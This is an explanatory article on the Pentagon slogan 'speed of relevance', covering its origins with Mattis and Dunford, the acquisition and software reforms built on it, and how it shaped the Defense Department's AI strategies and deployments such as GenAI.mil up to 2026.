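# "Speed of relevance": a Pentagon slogan and the debate over how fast to adopt military AI

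## What the phrase says and where it came from

"Speed of relevance" is a phrase from American defense policy that means delivering equipment or making a decision early enough to affect the outcome. Jim Mattis, then the US secretary of defense, made it official in the 2018 National Defense Strategy (NDS). Officials, officers and contractors have since used it to argue for faster purchasing, software delivery and adoption of artificial intelligence. In the debate over military AI, it has become shorthand for the view that late delivery is itself a danger.

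The National Defense Strategy (NDS) is the defense secretary's statement of priorities for the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War. Federal law requires one, normally every four years, and it must be consistent with the president's broader National Security Strategy. The 2018 edition is classified, and the public can read only an eleven-page synopsis, the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018).

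Mattis, who signed the strategy, had spent more than four decades in the Marine Corps and retired as a four-star general in 2013, according to the Hoover Institution's interview with him about the document. His main message was that competition with China and Russia had replaced terrorism as the department's first concern. This matters to the phrase because a military with no serious rival can wait longer for its equipment. Mattis wrote that for decades US forces could generally deploy, assemble and operate as they wanted, but that rivals now contested them on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.

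### The argument in the 2018 strategy

The phrase appears in the heading of a single paragraph, "Deliver performance at the speed of relevance", in the part of the summary about reforming the department. Most of the later debate stems from this short paragraph.

Mattis wrote that success "no longer goes to the country that develops a new technology first", but to the one that integrates it better and changes its way of fighting to suit. He gave no historical example, but an earlier page of the summary offers a reason. Many of the technologies that matter, including artificial intelligence, come from commercial companies, so rival states and even armed groups can get them too. That shortens the inventor's lead, and success then depends on how well a country uses the technology.

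Mattis then says the department is "over-optimized for exceptional performance" and, as a result, gives troops their decisions, policies and equipment late. His complaint is mostly about acquisition, the process by which the department sets requirements for equipment and software, buys them, tests them and puts them into use. If everyone in that process works to get the best possible aircraft or radio, and nobody is responsible for delivering it on time, it is likely to be excellent but arrive late.

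The remedy is to prioritize "speed of delivery, continuous adaptation, and frequent modular upgrades". A modular upgrade replaces one part of a system, such as its radio or its software, without redesigning the rest. Mattis also said the department must stop accepting cumbersome approval chains, money wasted where it brings no competitive gain, and "overly risk-averse thinking that impedes change".

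The argument's claim about winning does not by itself establish a need for speed. A country that integrates technology better need not be the one that gets it sooner. Integration takes training, new tactics and reorganized units, and a system that arrives early and confuses its operators has not been integrated. Mattis seems to have noticed this gap. When he launched the strategy at a Washington graduate school in January 2018, he used the phrase "speed of relevance" twice and repeated the sentence about winning with two extra words, saying that success goes to the country that integrates better and "more swiftly adapts its way of fighting" (*Remarks by Secretary Mattis on the National Defense Strategy*). The added words supply the link to speed that readers of the original sentence have to infer.

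The passage also limits its criticism to *cumbersome* approvals and *overly* risk-averse thinking, which nobody defends. It gives no test for the harder task of distinguishing an approval that only causes delay from one that catches a fault, and it does not mention safety or testing. Someone who wants to cut a safety review can therefore quote the passage and call the review cumbersome, while someone who wants to keep the review can quote the same passage and deny that it is.

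A paragraph on the following page describes the method. The department would change its incentives and reporting lines to reward speed, let designers trade some requirements against others, involve troops and intelligence analysts throughout, and buy from companies other than its usual defense contractors. It would also build prototypes and experiment with them before fixing the requirements, which reverses the customary order. Mattis expected this to lower costs, obsolescence and "acquisition risk", the risk that a program will overrun its budget, slip its schedule or fall short of its specifications. That differs from the risk that a system in the field hits the wrong target, which greater speed may or may not reduce.

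The heading refers to delivering "performance" at the speed of relevance, though people often paraphrase this as "capability". In Pentagon usage, "capability" usually means equipment or what a force can do with it, while "performance" in this part of the summary means results from the institution as a whole. Mattis contrasted a "culture of performance" with a bureaucracy devoted to thoroughness and to minimizing risk above all else, although the "exceptional performance" he complained of a few lines later is that of the equipment. He also listed decisions and policies alongside capabilities among the things that reach troops too late. The paraphrase leaves out decisions and policies, whose inclusion made room for a second meaning of the phrase.

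"Relevance" isn't defined either, but its opposite appears on the first page of the summary. Mattis warned there that without steady investment, the United States would end up with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people". At the launch, he said a force that fails to modernize "could dominate the last war, but be irrelevant to tomorrow's security". In both places he was asking Congress for predictable budgets, so the cause of irrelevance there is a lack of money, while in the reform section it is slow procedure. In each case, the idea is that equipment can work as designed and still be useless, because the war it suits is over or the enemy has learned to counter it.

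The speed in "speed of relevance" is therefore relative, with no set number or deadline. How fast is fast enough depends on what opponents are doing and how quickly the underlying technology becomes outdated, so a new submarine might be timely after many years and a software fix late after a week. The closest the summary comes to a figure is its criticism of electronics and software that stay in one configuration for more than a decade. AI appears in a separate section, on building a more lethal force, which includes a promise to apply commercial breakthroughs rapidly. The department's AI strategies later linked the slogan to AI.

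### Earlier wordings

The history of "speed of relevance" begins with a similar phrase, "speed of war". General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's senior military officer, was using it in January 2017. Dunford (2017), in *The Pace of Change*, recalled that as a lieutenant he had worn the same cold-weather gear as his father in Korea 27 years earlier and carried the same radios that troops had used in Vietnam. Decades later he visited a lieutenant in Afghanistan whose platoon was 40 miles from its nearest neighbors and exchanged voice, data and imagery by satellite in real time. He concluded that "decision space has collapsed", meaning that leaders have far less time to weigh their options before events overtake them, and that their staffs must "deliver options at the speed of war".

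In June 2017, Mattis told the Senate Armed Services Committee in his *Written Statement for the Record* that the Defense Department had to spot the military potential of commercial research and exploit it faster than its competitors. He said tight budgets and acquisition regulations were holding the department back.

The exact phrase was in public use by September 20, when Mattis addressed the Air Force Association. The Department of Defense's *Mattis: DoD Lines of Effort Include Building a More Lethal Force* (2017) quotes him warning that if "we fail to adapt … at the speed of relevance", American forces would lose the technical and tactical edge they had held since World War II. In the same speech he asked whether a small program needed the same procedures as a major aircraft, and whether the department should buy software separately from hardware.

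In December, Navy Secretary Richard Spencer used a variant, "speed of relevancy", at the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual gathering of defense officials and executives. Military Times' *US Navy secretary describes 'speed of relevancy' needed in the military* (2017) connects the phrase with rapid innovation he had seen in the Marine Corps and wanted the other services to copy. The NDS came out the next month.

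Dunford then applied the phrase to an argument he had already made. In *The Character of War and Strategic Landscape Have Changed*, Dunford (2018) wrote, "We must also be prepared to make decisions at the speed of relevance." The surrounding sentences nearly repeat ones he had published a year earlier, where he argued that failure at the start of a war was always damaging, that past wars left time to recover, and that nobody can now count on having that time. "Speed of war" still appears further down the same page.

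Commentators have credited both Mattis and Spencer with coining the phrase, and this evidence doesn't settle who did. The September 2017 speech favors Mattis because it predates Spencer's remark and the NDS, but it only shows that the phrase existed by then. Either man could have used the phrase earlier in a briefing that left no public record, or picked it up from a speechwriter.

### Two meanings

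Mattis and Dunford used the phrase for different purposes, Joe Dransfield argued in *How Relevant is the Speed of Relevance*, published in The Strategy Bridge in 2020. Dransfield was a Royal Navy exchange officer teaching at the US Naval War College. In his reading, Mattis was describing an organizational culture. Mattis wanted the department to shed its inertia and adapt faster to new ways of war, and he told the House Armed Services Committee much the same in February 2018. Dunford was describing the conditions under which senior leaders make decisions, and he wanted them to have more time.

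Dunford wanted to give leaders more time to think by speeding up everything that happens before the decision. *Global Integration Seeks to Buy Leaders Decision Time, Increase 'Speed of Relevance'* (Garamone, 2018) describes his method, based on an interview with him. Staffs build a shared picture of the threat and of where US forces are. They write worldwide plans in advance, so that a plan for war in Korea comes with supporting plans for every other major command, including those responsible for missile defense, cyber operations and nuclear deterrence. Then the secretary of defense and the commanders rehearse in exercises that show which decisions they would face in a real war. Working with a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, the Joint Staff already used AI to track major units, their abilities and their readiness, and Dunford said that a job that once took weeks now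 took seconds.

Mattis's meaning therefore covers the months and years between wanting a system and having it, while Dunford's covers the hours or days of a crisis. A program manager following Mattis wants the new system in the field soon, whereas a commander following Dunford wants information good enough to act on. A tool that is fielded quickly but gives unreliable answers uses up the time it was supposed to save the commander.

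Dransfield thought the two meanings could fit together, with Dunford's nested inside Mattis's. He also wanted to add an older one from Dunford's predecessor, General Martin Dempsey, who had sought speed through mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. Dransfield argued that a force needs Dempsey's speed, which comes from the bottom of the hierarchy, and Dunford's, which comes from the top, to work as one system. He answered the objection that none of this is new by saying that the time available keeps shrinking, though he granted that Alexander the Great had won battles by adapting faster than his enemies.

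Dransfield worried about how people were using the phrase. He found that the Air Force emphasized technology and acquisition, including an ambition to build the next fighter in under five years. An Army source described it in human terms, as "better rigor, better relationships, better ideas, and getting them faster". The Navy tended to prefer its own expression, "high-velocity outcomes". Raytheon, a large weapons maker, had a video series called "Innovation at the Speed of Relevance". Coverage of the department's move to cloud computing tied the phrase to information technology. However, the sentence Dransfield quoted there matches one in the Lexington Institute's *DoD's Move To The Cloud Is Critical*, which is the work of a think tank, not a statement of the department's own position.

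Dransfield admitted that a critic could accuse him of picking examples to suit his case. He first noticed the confusion among his own students, in seminars between 2017 and 2019, and he did not count uses of the phrase. His survey shows that the phrase had several meanings within two years of the NDS, but not how often the difference caused trouble. Later use suggests that both senses lasted. Prescott (2021), in *Improving the Battle Rhythm to Operate at the Speed of Relevance*, applied the words to the routine of a military headquarters, which is Dunford's subject and has little to do with buying equipment.

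He warned that people who use the phrase "believe themselves to be in agreement with the original intent" but are not. An acquisition official who wants fewer approvals, a general who wants better briefings and a contractor who wants a sale can all endorse the slogan without noticing that they disagree.

Dransfield called the phrase disposable but its essence indispensable. Last, he doubted that anyone could easily check whether the force had achieved the speed of relevance. A headquarters can time its own decisions, but it cannot readily confirm that they are faster than the enemy's or still good at that pace. The only full test is a real contest with a capable opponent. Mattis's meaning is easier to measure, at least in part, because an official can count the months from a decision to build something to its use in the field. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the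 secretary, put this measure, known as cycle time, at the center of its study of the department's software. A falling cycle time shows that the department has become faster, but whether it is fast enough still depends on the opponent.

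## Faster buying of software and weapons

In the defense authorization act for 2018, Congress ordered the Defense Innovation Board to study software and recommend changes in law, regulation and practice. *Chapter 0. README* (Defense Innovation Board, 2019), a draft summary published in January, called the Defense Department's processes for planning and buying software "among the worst bottlenecks" to fielding equipment "at the speed of relevance". The March draft, *Software is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019), kept the phrase. The two-page summary of the final version, also titled *Software is Never Done* (Defense Innovation Board, 2019), changed it to "speed of (mission) need" but made the same argument.

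### The board's themes and targets

The board's main theme was that speed and cycle time are the most important measures for managing software. Most of the department's projects followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials spend years writing requirements, choose a contractor and then wait until the software meets every item on the list. McQuade and colleagues argued that by then the users often need something else and the enemy has changed tactics. In a draft guide to software metrics, the Defense Innovation Board (2018) had already criticized the department's usual measures, lines of code and programmer productivity, which are easy to count but do not reliably predict cost, schedule or performance.

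The board also stressed talent. The January draft repeats a remark by Steve Jobs that the best hardware is at most twice as good as the average, while the best programmer can be 50 or 100 times as good. Those figures are anecdotal, but the board specifically objected that government pay and promotion rewarded years of service over skill. It wanted a proper career track for programmers.

The remaining theme of "Software is Never Done" was that software is unlike hardware. Changing an aircraft after production starts is expensive, whereas a programmer can copy, alter or withdraw software at almost no cost. The board therefore saw no point at which development should stop and maintenance begin, hence the title. It added that software itself varies, and its 2018 guide sets separate targets for four types.

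| Time needed to | Off-the-shelf apps | Customized commercial software | Custom software on ordinary computers | Software embedded in custom hardware | Typical for the department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field a first useful version | under 1 month | under 3 months | under 6 months | under 1 year | 3–5 years |
| Field a high-priority new function | not applicable | under 1 month | under 3 months | under 3 months | 1–5 years |
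| Fix a newly found security hole | under 1 week | under 1 week | under 1 week | under 1 week | 1–18 months |
| Put finished code into use | under 1 week | under 1 hour | under 1 day | under 1 month | 1–18 months |
| Run a full automated retest | not applicable | under 1 day | under 1 day | under 1 week | 2 years |

The board called these targets notional, and drew on good practice in the software industry to set them.

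The guide is stricter about software embedded in things like engine controls and shipboard radar. The board wanted such software tested extensively before use, with automated tests covering all of the code and fewer than 1 percent of changes failing. But the board had no baseline for most measures of quality. In the column of typical department values, it put question marks beside test coverage, the share of bugs caught before fielding, the share of changes that fail and the time to recover from an outage. Without those figures, the department would have had trouble showing later whether its software had become better or worse, even though it could show that the software arrived sooner.

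### From requirement to fielding

A conventional weapons program passes through several stages before full production. A military service writes down what it needs, and until late 2025 the Joint Staff reviewed and validated that document through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). Analysts compare possible solutions. At Milestone A, a senior official allows the program to start maturing its technology. Full development begins after approval at Milestone B, and production begins after approval at Milestone C, at first in small numbers. Independent testers then try the weapon under realistic combat conditions. By law, a major program cannot go beyond that first small batch until the testing is complete and Congress has the testing director's report.

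*Defense Innovation Board Do's and Don'ts for Software* (McQuade, Medin and Murray, 2018) describes where this sequence delays software. Officials spend two years on overly detailed requirements. Getting a planned budget funded takes another two years or more, and maintenance funds cannot pay for new features. Security specialists examine the product only after the contractor has finished it, when changes are hardest to make. The paper recommends running independent testing alongside deployment, with automated tests that keep pace with each release. Deployment would no longer wait for independent testing to finish, so some troops would be using the software before then.

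In January 2020 the department replaced its single default sequence with six routes, which it calls pathways. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020) lets program managers choose one, or combine several, to suit what they are buying. The conventional sequence remains for large military systems, and there are separate routes for business systems and for services. The other three are meant to be fast:

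- Urgent capability acquisition is for needs that arise in the field, and aims to deliver in under two years.
- The middle tier of acquisition covers rapid prototyping and rapid fielding. A prototyping program has five years to field a prototype that works in realistic conditions. A fielding program uses proven technology, and must start production within six months and finish fielding within five years.
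- Software acquisition puts users, developers, testers and security experts on the same small teams, which release software in frequent installments.

The middle tier saves time mainly at the start, because its programs skip the JCIDS review, while the software pathway saves time throughout. *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness* (O'Hearn, Smith and Creel, 2026) traces the software pathway to the board's study and later pilot programs. The pathway's central rule is that a program must show, within a year of first committing development money, that its software is usable in operations. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*, programs on the pathway also report the board's measures of cycle time, lead time and frequency of deployment twice a year. Officials use these figures to judge the pathway as a whole, not to oversee individual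 programs.

### The slogan in the rulebook

The phrase became formal policy in September 2020, when Deputy Secretary David Norquist signed a new version of Directive 5000.01, *The Defense Acquisition System* (2020), which governs all Department of Defense acquisition. Its first policy is "Deliver Performance at the Speed of Relevance", the heading from the NDS. Under that policy are six instructions, none with a deadline: empower program managers, simplify policy, tailor the approach to the program, analyze data, "actively manage risk", and plan for support and maintenance.

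The directive lists 25 policies, and the slogan is the first. Another calls for testing throughout the process to determine whether systems are effective, survivable and "safe for intended use". The directive has no rule for choosing between the two when a program manager cannot satisfy both. The Department of Defense called the rewrite one of the most transformational changes to acquisition policy in decades, but the Naval Postgraduate School noted that the basic structure and length had hardly changed since the 2018 version. The school's view seems more accurate for the directive itself, since the new time limits are in the instructions for the pathways. Middle-tier programs, one of the department's main fast routes, are exempt from most of the directive's procedures.

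Early in 2020, General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the department's old processes were slow because "by design, they're built to remove risk," according to the Department of Defense's *Speed Must Be Put Back Into DOD, Hyten Says*. He thought any process with that purpose becomes bureaucratic. His main example was hypersonic missiles. The United States had led the field a decade earlier, but after two programs failed, officials studied the failures for years and canceled the work. North Korea, by contrast, had learned from its failed launches, changed the designs and flown again.

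Hyten's examples are launches and test flights, so they support testing sooner and more often, not less testing. He also limited his call for speed to cases where no human life is involved. That includes testing an unmanned missile over an empty range, but it excludes most weapons once troops have them.

### The 2025 overhaul

After five years of the pathways, the department still could not test, buy and field new technology in quantity within weeks or months, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation* (January 2025). The board counted 27 major investigations of defense acquisition between 1960 and 2009 and concluded that leaders had plenty of ideas but had failed to change incentives. It called for more tolerance of failure and a commitment to field five to ten important new capabilities "inside 2027".

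In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the software pathway the preferred route for all software development in weapons and business systems. He also made two flexible contracting methods the default for that pathway. In the first, companies propose products for a problem the department describes. The second is exempt from many of the usual federal purchasing rules.

Hegseth announced the larger overhaul on November 7, telling an audience of executives and officers that "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle," as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Overhaul of DOD Acquisition Systems*. In the Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform*, officials promised troops critical capabilities "at the speed of relevance". The department's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* applies the phrase to a new Wartime Production Unit, a team of manufacturing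 specialists who are to raise the output of American factories, so speed there refers to volume as much as novelty.

The biggest procedural change was the end of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). Under the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), each military service decides its own requirements. The Joint Staff reviews only what the law requires, with 15 days and one round of comments to do it. Officials promised no new layers of review, although the memo sets up a board to match money to the most pressing joint problems and an office to run experiments with industry.

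The strategy also tells officials to "accept more risk" and to buy equipment that arrives sooner even if it misses some requirements. It would replace the formal comparison of alternatives with experiments and demonstrations. It promises better test ranges and more testers but fewer people overseeing them. Hegseth had already made cuts to the independent testing office earlier that year.

Mattis had offered no way to tell a useful approval from a cumbersome one. A draft of the main November memo, obtained by Breaking Defense (2025), would require anyone who wants to keep a procedure, committee or review to show that it speeds up delivery. This standard is lopsided because it considers only speed. A review that makes a weapon safer but delays it by a month would fail unless its defenders could show that the faults it caught would have caused a longer delay later.

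Congress supported the general direction in its defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which requires the secretary to ensure that the acquisition system equips the forces quickly and as cost-effectively as practicable.

### Delivery against promise

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews the department's most expensive weapons every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, found that the average time for a major program to deliver even an initial capability had risen from almost 12 years to more than 12. GAO expected the average to rise further because several programs had postponed intermediate steps without moving their delivery dates, which suggests that those dates are unrealistic.

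That average is a poor test of the latest reforms because it includes large ships and aircraft that began long before the pathways existed, and the November 2025 changes were only eight months old. Still, the biggest programs were getting slower more than eight years after Mattis complained about late deliveries.

The middle tier is a fairer test, since its purpose is speed. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 had immature technology at entry, meaning that important parts had not been shown to work well enough to start development. GAO also checked eight programs still on the pathway and found that seven still had immature technology. Some programs were reaching the end of their time with nothing ready to field. The five-year limit therefore sets a date for leaving the pathway but does not ensure that soldiers will have the weapon by then. The Army's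 augmented-reality headset for infantry used both rapid prototyping and rapid fielding, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) lists it among the programs that have yet to deliver.

Replicator's target was easier to check. In August 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks promised to field several thousand autonomous drones, cheap enough to lose in combat, within 18 to 24 months. When the two years ended in August 2025, deliveries were in the hundreds, according to news reports. The program clearly missed its target, though hundreds of drones in two years is quick compared with the 12-year average. But small drones are far simpler than bombers or submarines, so Replicator is weak evidence that the department could build those faster.

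The evidence on software is mixed. GAO found more weapon programs using modern development methods, even outside the software pathway. O'Hearn, Smith and Creel, whose institute at Carnegie Mellon University helped design the pathway, describe teams that adopted the new forms without changing their habits. Some copied long requirements documents into a template that called for a short statement of need. Others learned of delivery delays too late to act on them.

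### Whether skipped steps come back

Critics of fast acquisition say that a program that skips an early step usually goes over budget, falls behind schedule or fails later. GAO's findings on the middle tier support them. Nine programs that entered with several immature technologies made little progress in maturing them. GAO recommended that programs either begin with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the department agreed. Similarly, according to the Defense Innovation Board's own metrics guide, a bug found late in development or after release can cost ten times as much as one found early.

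The reformers agree that finding faults late is expensive, but argue that working faster exposes them sooner. If a team releases a small piece of software every few weeks, users find its faults soon after the code is written, when little else depends on it. Under the waterfall process, the same faults can go unnoticed for years. The board concluded in its January 2019 draft that working faster reduces cost and risk and makes software more reliable.

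GAO largely agrees with this method. For years it has urged the department to start with a minimum viable product, the simplest version that users would find worth having, and to improve it in repeated cycles. GAO complains that few weapon programs do this. Many have adopted the shorter schedule without the small first version that makes such a schedule realistic. On this point the auditors and the reformers disagree less than their tone suggests. The middle tier's failures are stronger evidence against how the department used it than against frequent releases.

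The reply is weaker where a team cannot easily undo a mistake. It depends on users noticing a fault before it does much harm, and on a correction reaching every copy. McQuade, Medin and Murray published comments from people familiar with government acquisition who doubted that all of this holds for the military. A confusing update to a consumer app annoys its users, but one to a weapon can have much worse consequences. A submarine on patrol may also have no connection to receive a fix.

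## The phrase in the department's AI plans

The Defense Department applied the slogan to AI within a year of the 2018 NDS. In its AI plans, the department repeats the software reformers' case for releasing early and often, and also promises that AI will help commanders decide faster. These are separate goals, close to the meanings that Mattis and Dunford gave the phrase, though the plans often treat them as one. An organization can install an AI tool quickly and use it for paperwork, or spend years testing a tool that then gives answers in seconds.

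### Three strategies, 2018 to 2023

The phrase appears five times in the Department of Defense's *DoD Cloud Strategy* (2018), counting an epigraph from Mattis. The department planned to move data and programs from its own scattered computers to commercial data centers, reached over a network. In one passage, officials used the slogan in Mattis's sense, complaining that a lack of guidance made it hard "to evolve with technology at the speed of relevance". In the passage on AI, they used it in a sense closer to Dunford's, writing that decision makers needed AI and other data analysis "at the speed of relevance to make time-critical decisions rapidly in the field".

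The cloud mattered to AI because an algorithm can only use data it can access, and the department kept its data in many disconnected systems. Officials expected that pooling the data would allow "analytical decisions at machine speed". Their partial solution for units out of contact, such as a submarine on patrol, was rugged devices that work offline and synchronize when the connection returns, although the crew would be using old software until then.

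The strategy pairs speed with security. Officials promised independent assessments and "red teams", friendly attackers who look for weaknesses. Those checks can show that a network is secure, but not that an algorithm running on it gives good advice. Officials also planned to begin with a single main provider, to "maximize pace and minimize risk". The department awarded the contract to Microsoft but, after a long court fight over the award, canceled it in 2021.

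The department released the public summary of its first AI strategy in February 2019. The summary does not use the slogan, but it follows the same reasoning. The Department of Defense (2018) warned that failure to adopt AI would result in "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people", repeating words from the NDS. In the AI strategy, the danger comes from failing to adopt one technology rather than from a lack of money, so even a well-funded military could become irrelevant.

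Officials wanted to speed up adoption through a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which would try out AI tools and spread the successful ones. They made military ethics and AI safety one of five lines of effort, alongside delivering AI, building shared infrastructure, training a workforce and working with partners. They promised research into making AI systems less likely to have accidents or behave unexpectedly, and into what happens when several systems interact. They also cited an existing directive that requires realistic and rigorous testing of autonomous weapons.

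The summary openly acknowledges that new technology can bring "new forms of brittleness and error" into the work it improves. It recommends failing "quickly, early, and on a small scale". The small scale matters because a faulty tool for predicting which aircraft parts will break does limited harm if one squadron is trying it, and much more if the whole Air Force depends on it. But officials set no rule for what to do if delivery got ahead of the safety research.

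The slogan returned in the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), which replaced the 2018 AI strategy. It appears there twice, once about seizing technological advances and once about contracting, where officials wanted new products "delivered responsibly at the speed of relevance". The second passage calls for both speed and caution without specifying which takes priority.

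In the strategy, officials said they wanted to measure deployment speed "in hours or days, not months or years". Developers, users and testers would work together, as on the software pathway. Someone who asked for an advanced decision-making model might first get a simple dashboard, then use it to work out what to ask for next. Officials proposed to manage the technical vulnerabilities that come with wider use "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment powered by campaigns of learning".

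The strategy still required tools to pass "rigorous testing" before wide adoption, and it put responsible AI, the department's program for lawful and reliable systems, at the top of its pyramid of needs. But it moved some of the work of finding faults from before release to after.

### How the January 2026 strategy works

The Department of War (2026) set out its current AI strategy in a six-page memo that Hegseth issued on January 9. Hegseth relied on deadlines, monthly reports and the power to waive rules, whereas the 2023 strategy had relied heavily on building consensus among offices.

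The plan centers on seven "pace-setting projects" covering combat, intelligence and office work. Each has one accountable leader, who reports progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. Each project had six months to give its first demonstration with real users. Every military service, major command and defense agency also had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own that would follow the same model. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022, ranks this wider group of projects by speed and impact.

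A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute and pass other obstacles up for a decision. Hegseth's list of possible "blockers" includes data sharing, contracting and hiring, but also security authorizations and test and evaluation. The board cannot waive the law on independent testing of major weapons or the binding provisions in the 2026 defense authorization act, which Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* treats as a second source of rules for program managers, alongside the memo. But many of the department's own safeguards are policy rather than law, and the board could apparently waive those under the memo's wording.

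The memo also sets a specific deadline, which the slogan does not. Hegseth wanted the latest frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. The pace of adoption therefore depends on when AI companies release models rather than on what the enemy does. The rule is also based on how new a model is, which is only a rough guide to whether it does a military job better than the one it replaces.

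Hegseth called cycle time and adoption rates "decisive variables". He ordered measures of how fast the projects deploy their tools, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and said future funding would depend mainly on the last two. Usage is the easiest of these to count and to inflate. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff could not bring a product to the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once. The official wanted them to learn a new skill, which may well be sensible, but such a rule raises the adoption rate whether or not the work improves.

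In the memo, Hegseth wrote "speed wins", told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment", but he used neither "speed of relevance" nor "wartime speed". The newer slogan comes from the speech in which he presented the strategy three days later, published as the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. He said "wartime speed" three times in that speech and never used the older phrase. Michael spoke of a "rapid wartime pace" in the press release issued the same day, the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*.

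"Wartime speed" has replaced "speed of relevance" in the department's talk about AI, though officials had used the older phrase for acquisition reform only two months before. The older phrase lets people ask what a delivery has to be in time for, and the answer may leave time to test, whereas "wartime" implies that the answer is always "now". Hegseth keeps some of the older idea in the memo when he asks for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", which compares the department's speed with an opponent's.

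### What the department has fielded

The clearest success is GenAI.mil, a website where military and civilian staff can use commercial AI models for unclassified work. The department opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about 500,000 seemed to use it nearly every day.

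The count is uncertain. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported almost the same total in early July, so either growth had nearly stopped or officials were repeating an old figure. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) then gave a weekly number larger than the total officials had given two days earlier. The two figures cannot both be right if they count the same people. Either way, more than half the workforce had tried the site within a year, which is very fast for the Pentagon.

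New models arrived more slowly. In January, Hegseth said that xAI's Grok would join GenAI.mil later that month, but it joined on August 31. ChatGPT arrived the same day, about two months after the date reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). Its launch followed months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). An official nevertheless told Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, "We are moving at wartime speed". The delays show that Hegseth's memo did not eliminate security checks, but they don't prove that the 30-day target is impossible, because these were new suppliers and updates to approved products may go faster.

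Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic wanted the contract to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the department insisted on access for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, the department labeled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed from national security systems. A federal district judge ruled against the department in August, but a separate case was still before an appeals court in September.

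By then, Michael said, the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers. He called the transition "great" and said users of Maven, Palantir's military intelligence and command system, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. He also said relying on a single model had been a mistake. Having several suppliers makes it easier to keep up with the best models, but the department's contract terms had excluded one supplier.

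Some staff found the approved tools limited. An official who paid for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes with it accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil could not connect to the official's inbox or to other software, and the official could not build agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. This is one anonymous account, and it seems inconsistent with the department's claim that staff had built 100,000 agents on the site by April. But it shows that the number of users is a poor measure of what they can do with the tools. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said in September that there was also not enough computing power to put AI into everything.

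The other projects have fewer reported results. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026), a mid-year summary by an organizer of defense industry events, lists activity for some of them and only goals for others.

| Project | Aim | Progress reported by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find and test new ways of fighting with AI | Troops sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, toward inflatable tanks in January; the AI office chose 25 companies for a further trial scheduled for June |
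| Agent Network | Use AI agents in battle management, from planning to strikes | Launched in June with three major commands |
| Ender's Foundry | Build better simulations of war against AI-equipped enemies | Aims only |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours | Aims only |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more responsive and its effects easier to read | Aims only |
| GenAI.mil | Give all personnel access to frontier models | About 1.7 million users |
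| Enterprise Agents | Write a playbook for building office agents | Aims only, though staff were already building agents on GenAI.mil |

DefenseScoop (2026) said more plainly that the swarm project is meant to produce new tools for locating and destroying targets. An experiment with four drones and some inflatable tanks is a reasonable early step, but it is far from a fielded weapon.

Agent Network is closer to operations. The department launched it on June 25, according to MeriTalk, two weeks before the six-month deadline. Defense One (2026) reported that its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders targeting options "within seconds". The department said that the network does not choose or strike targets by itself, and promised testing and oversight. Meeting the deadline does not show whether the network gives commanders better options.

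### The 2025 reorganization of the AI office

In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the Chief Digital and AI Office, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under Michael. Supporters argued that a single technology chief could connect research to fielding and settle disputes between offices sooner. Critics, including former officials, saw the move as a demotion and feared that the office would lose its access to top leaders and gain another layer of management, at a time when many of its senior staff were leaving.

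GenAI.mil opened four months after the move, which favors the supporters. But the office had done some of the preparation before the move, signing agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in June and July. The critics could point to turnover, since Stanley took over in January 2026 from a chief who had served less than a year. The late arrival of ChatGPT, though, seems to be due more to security testing than to the reporting line.

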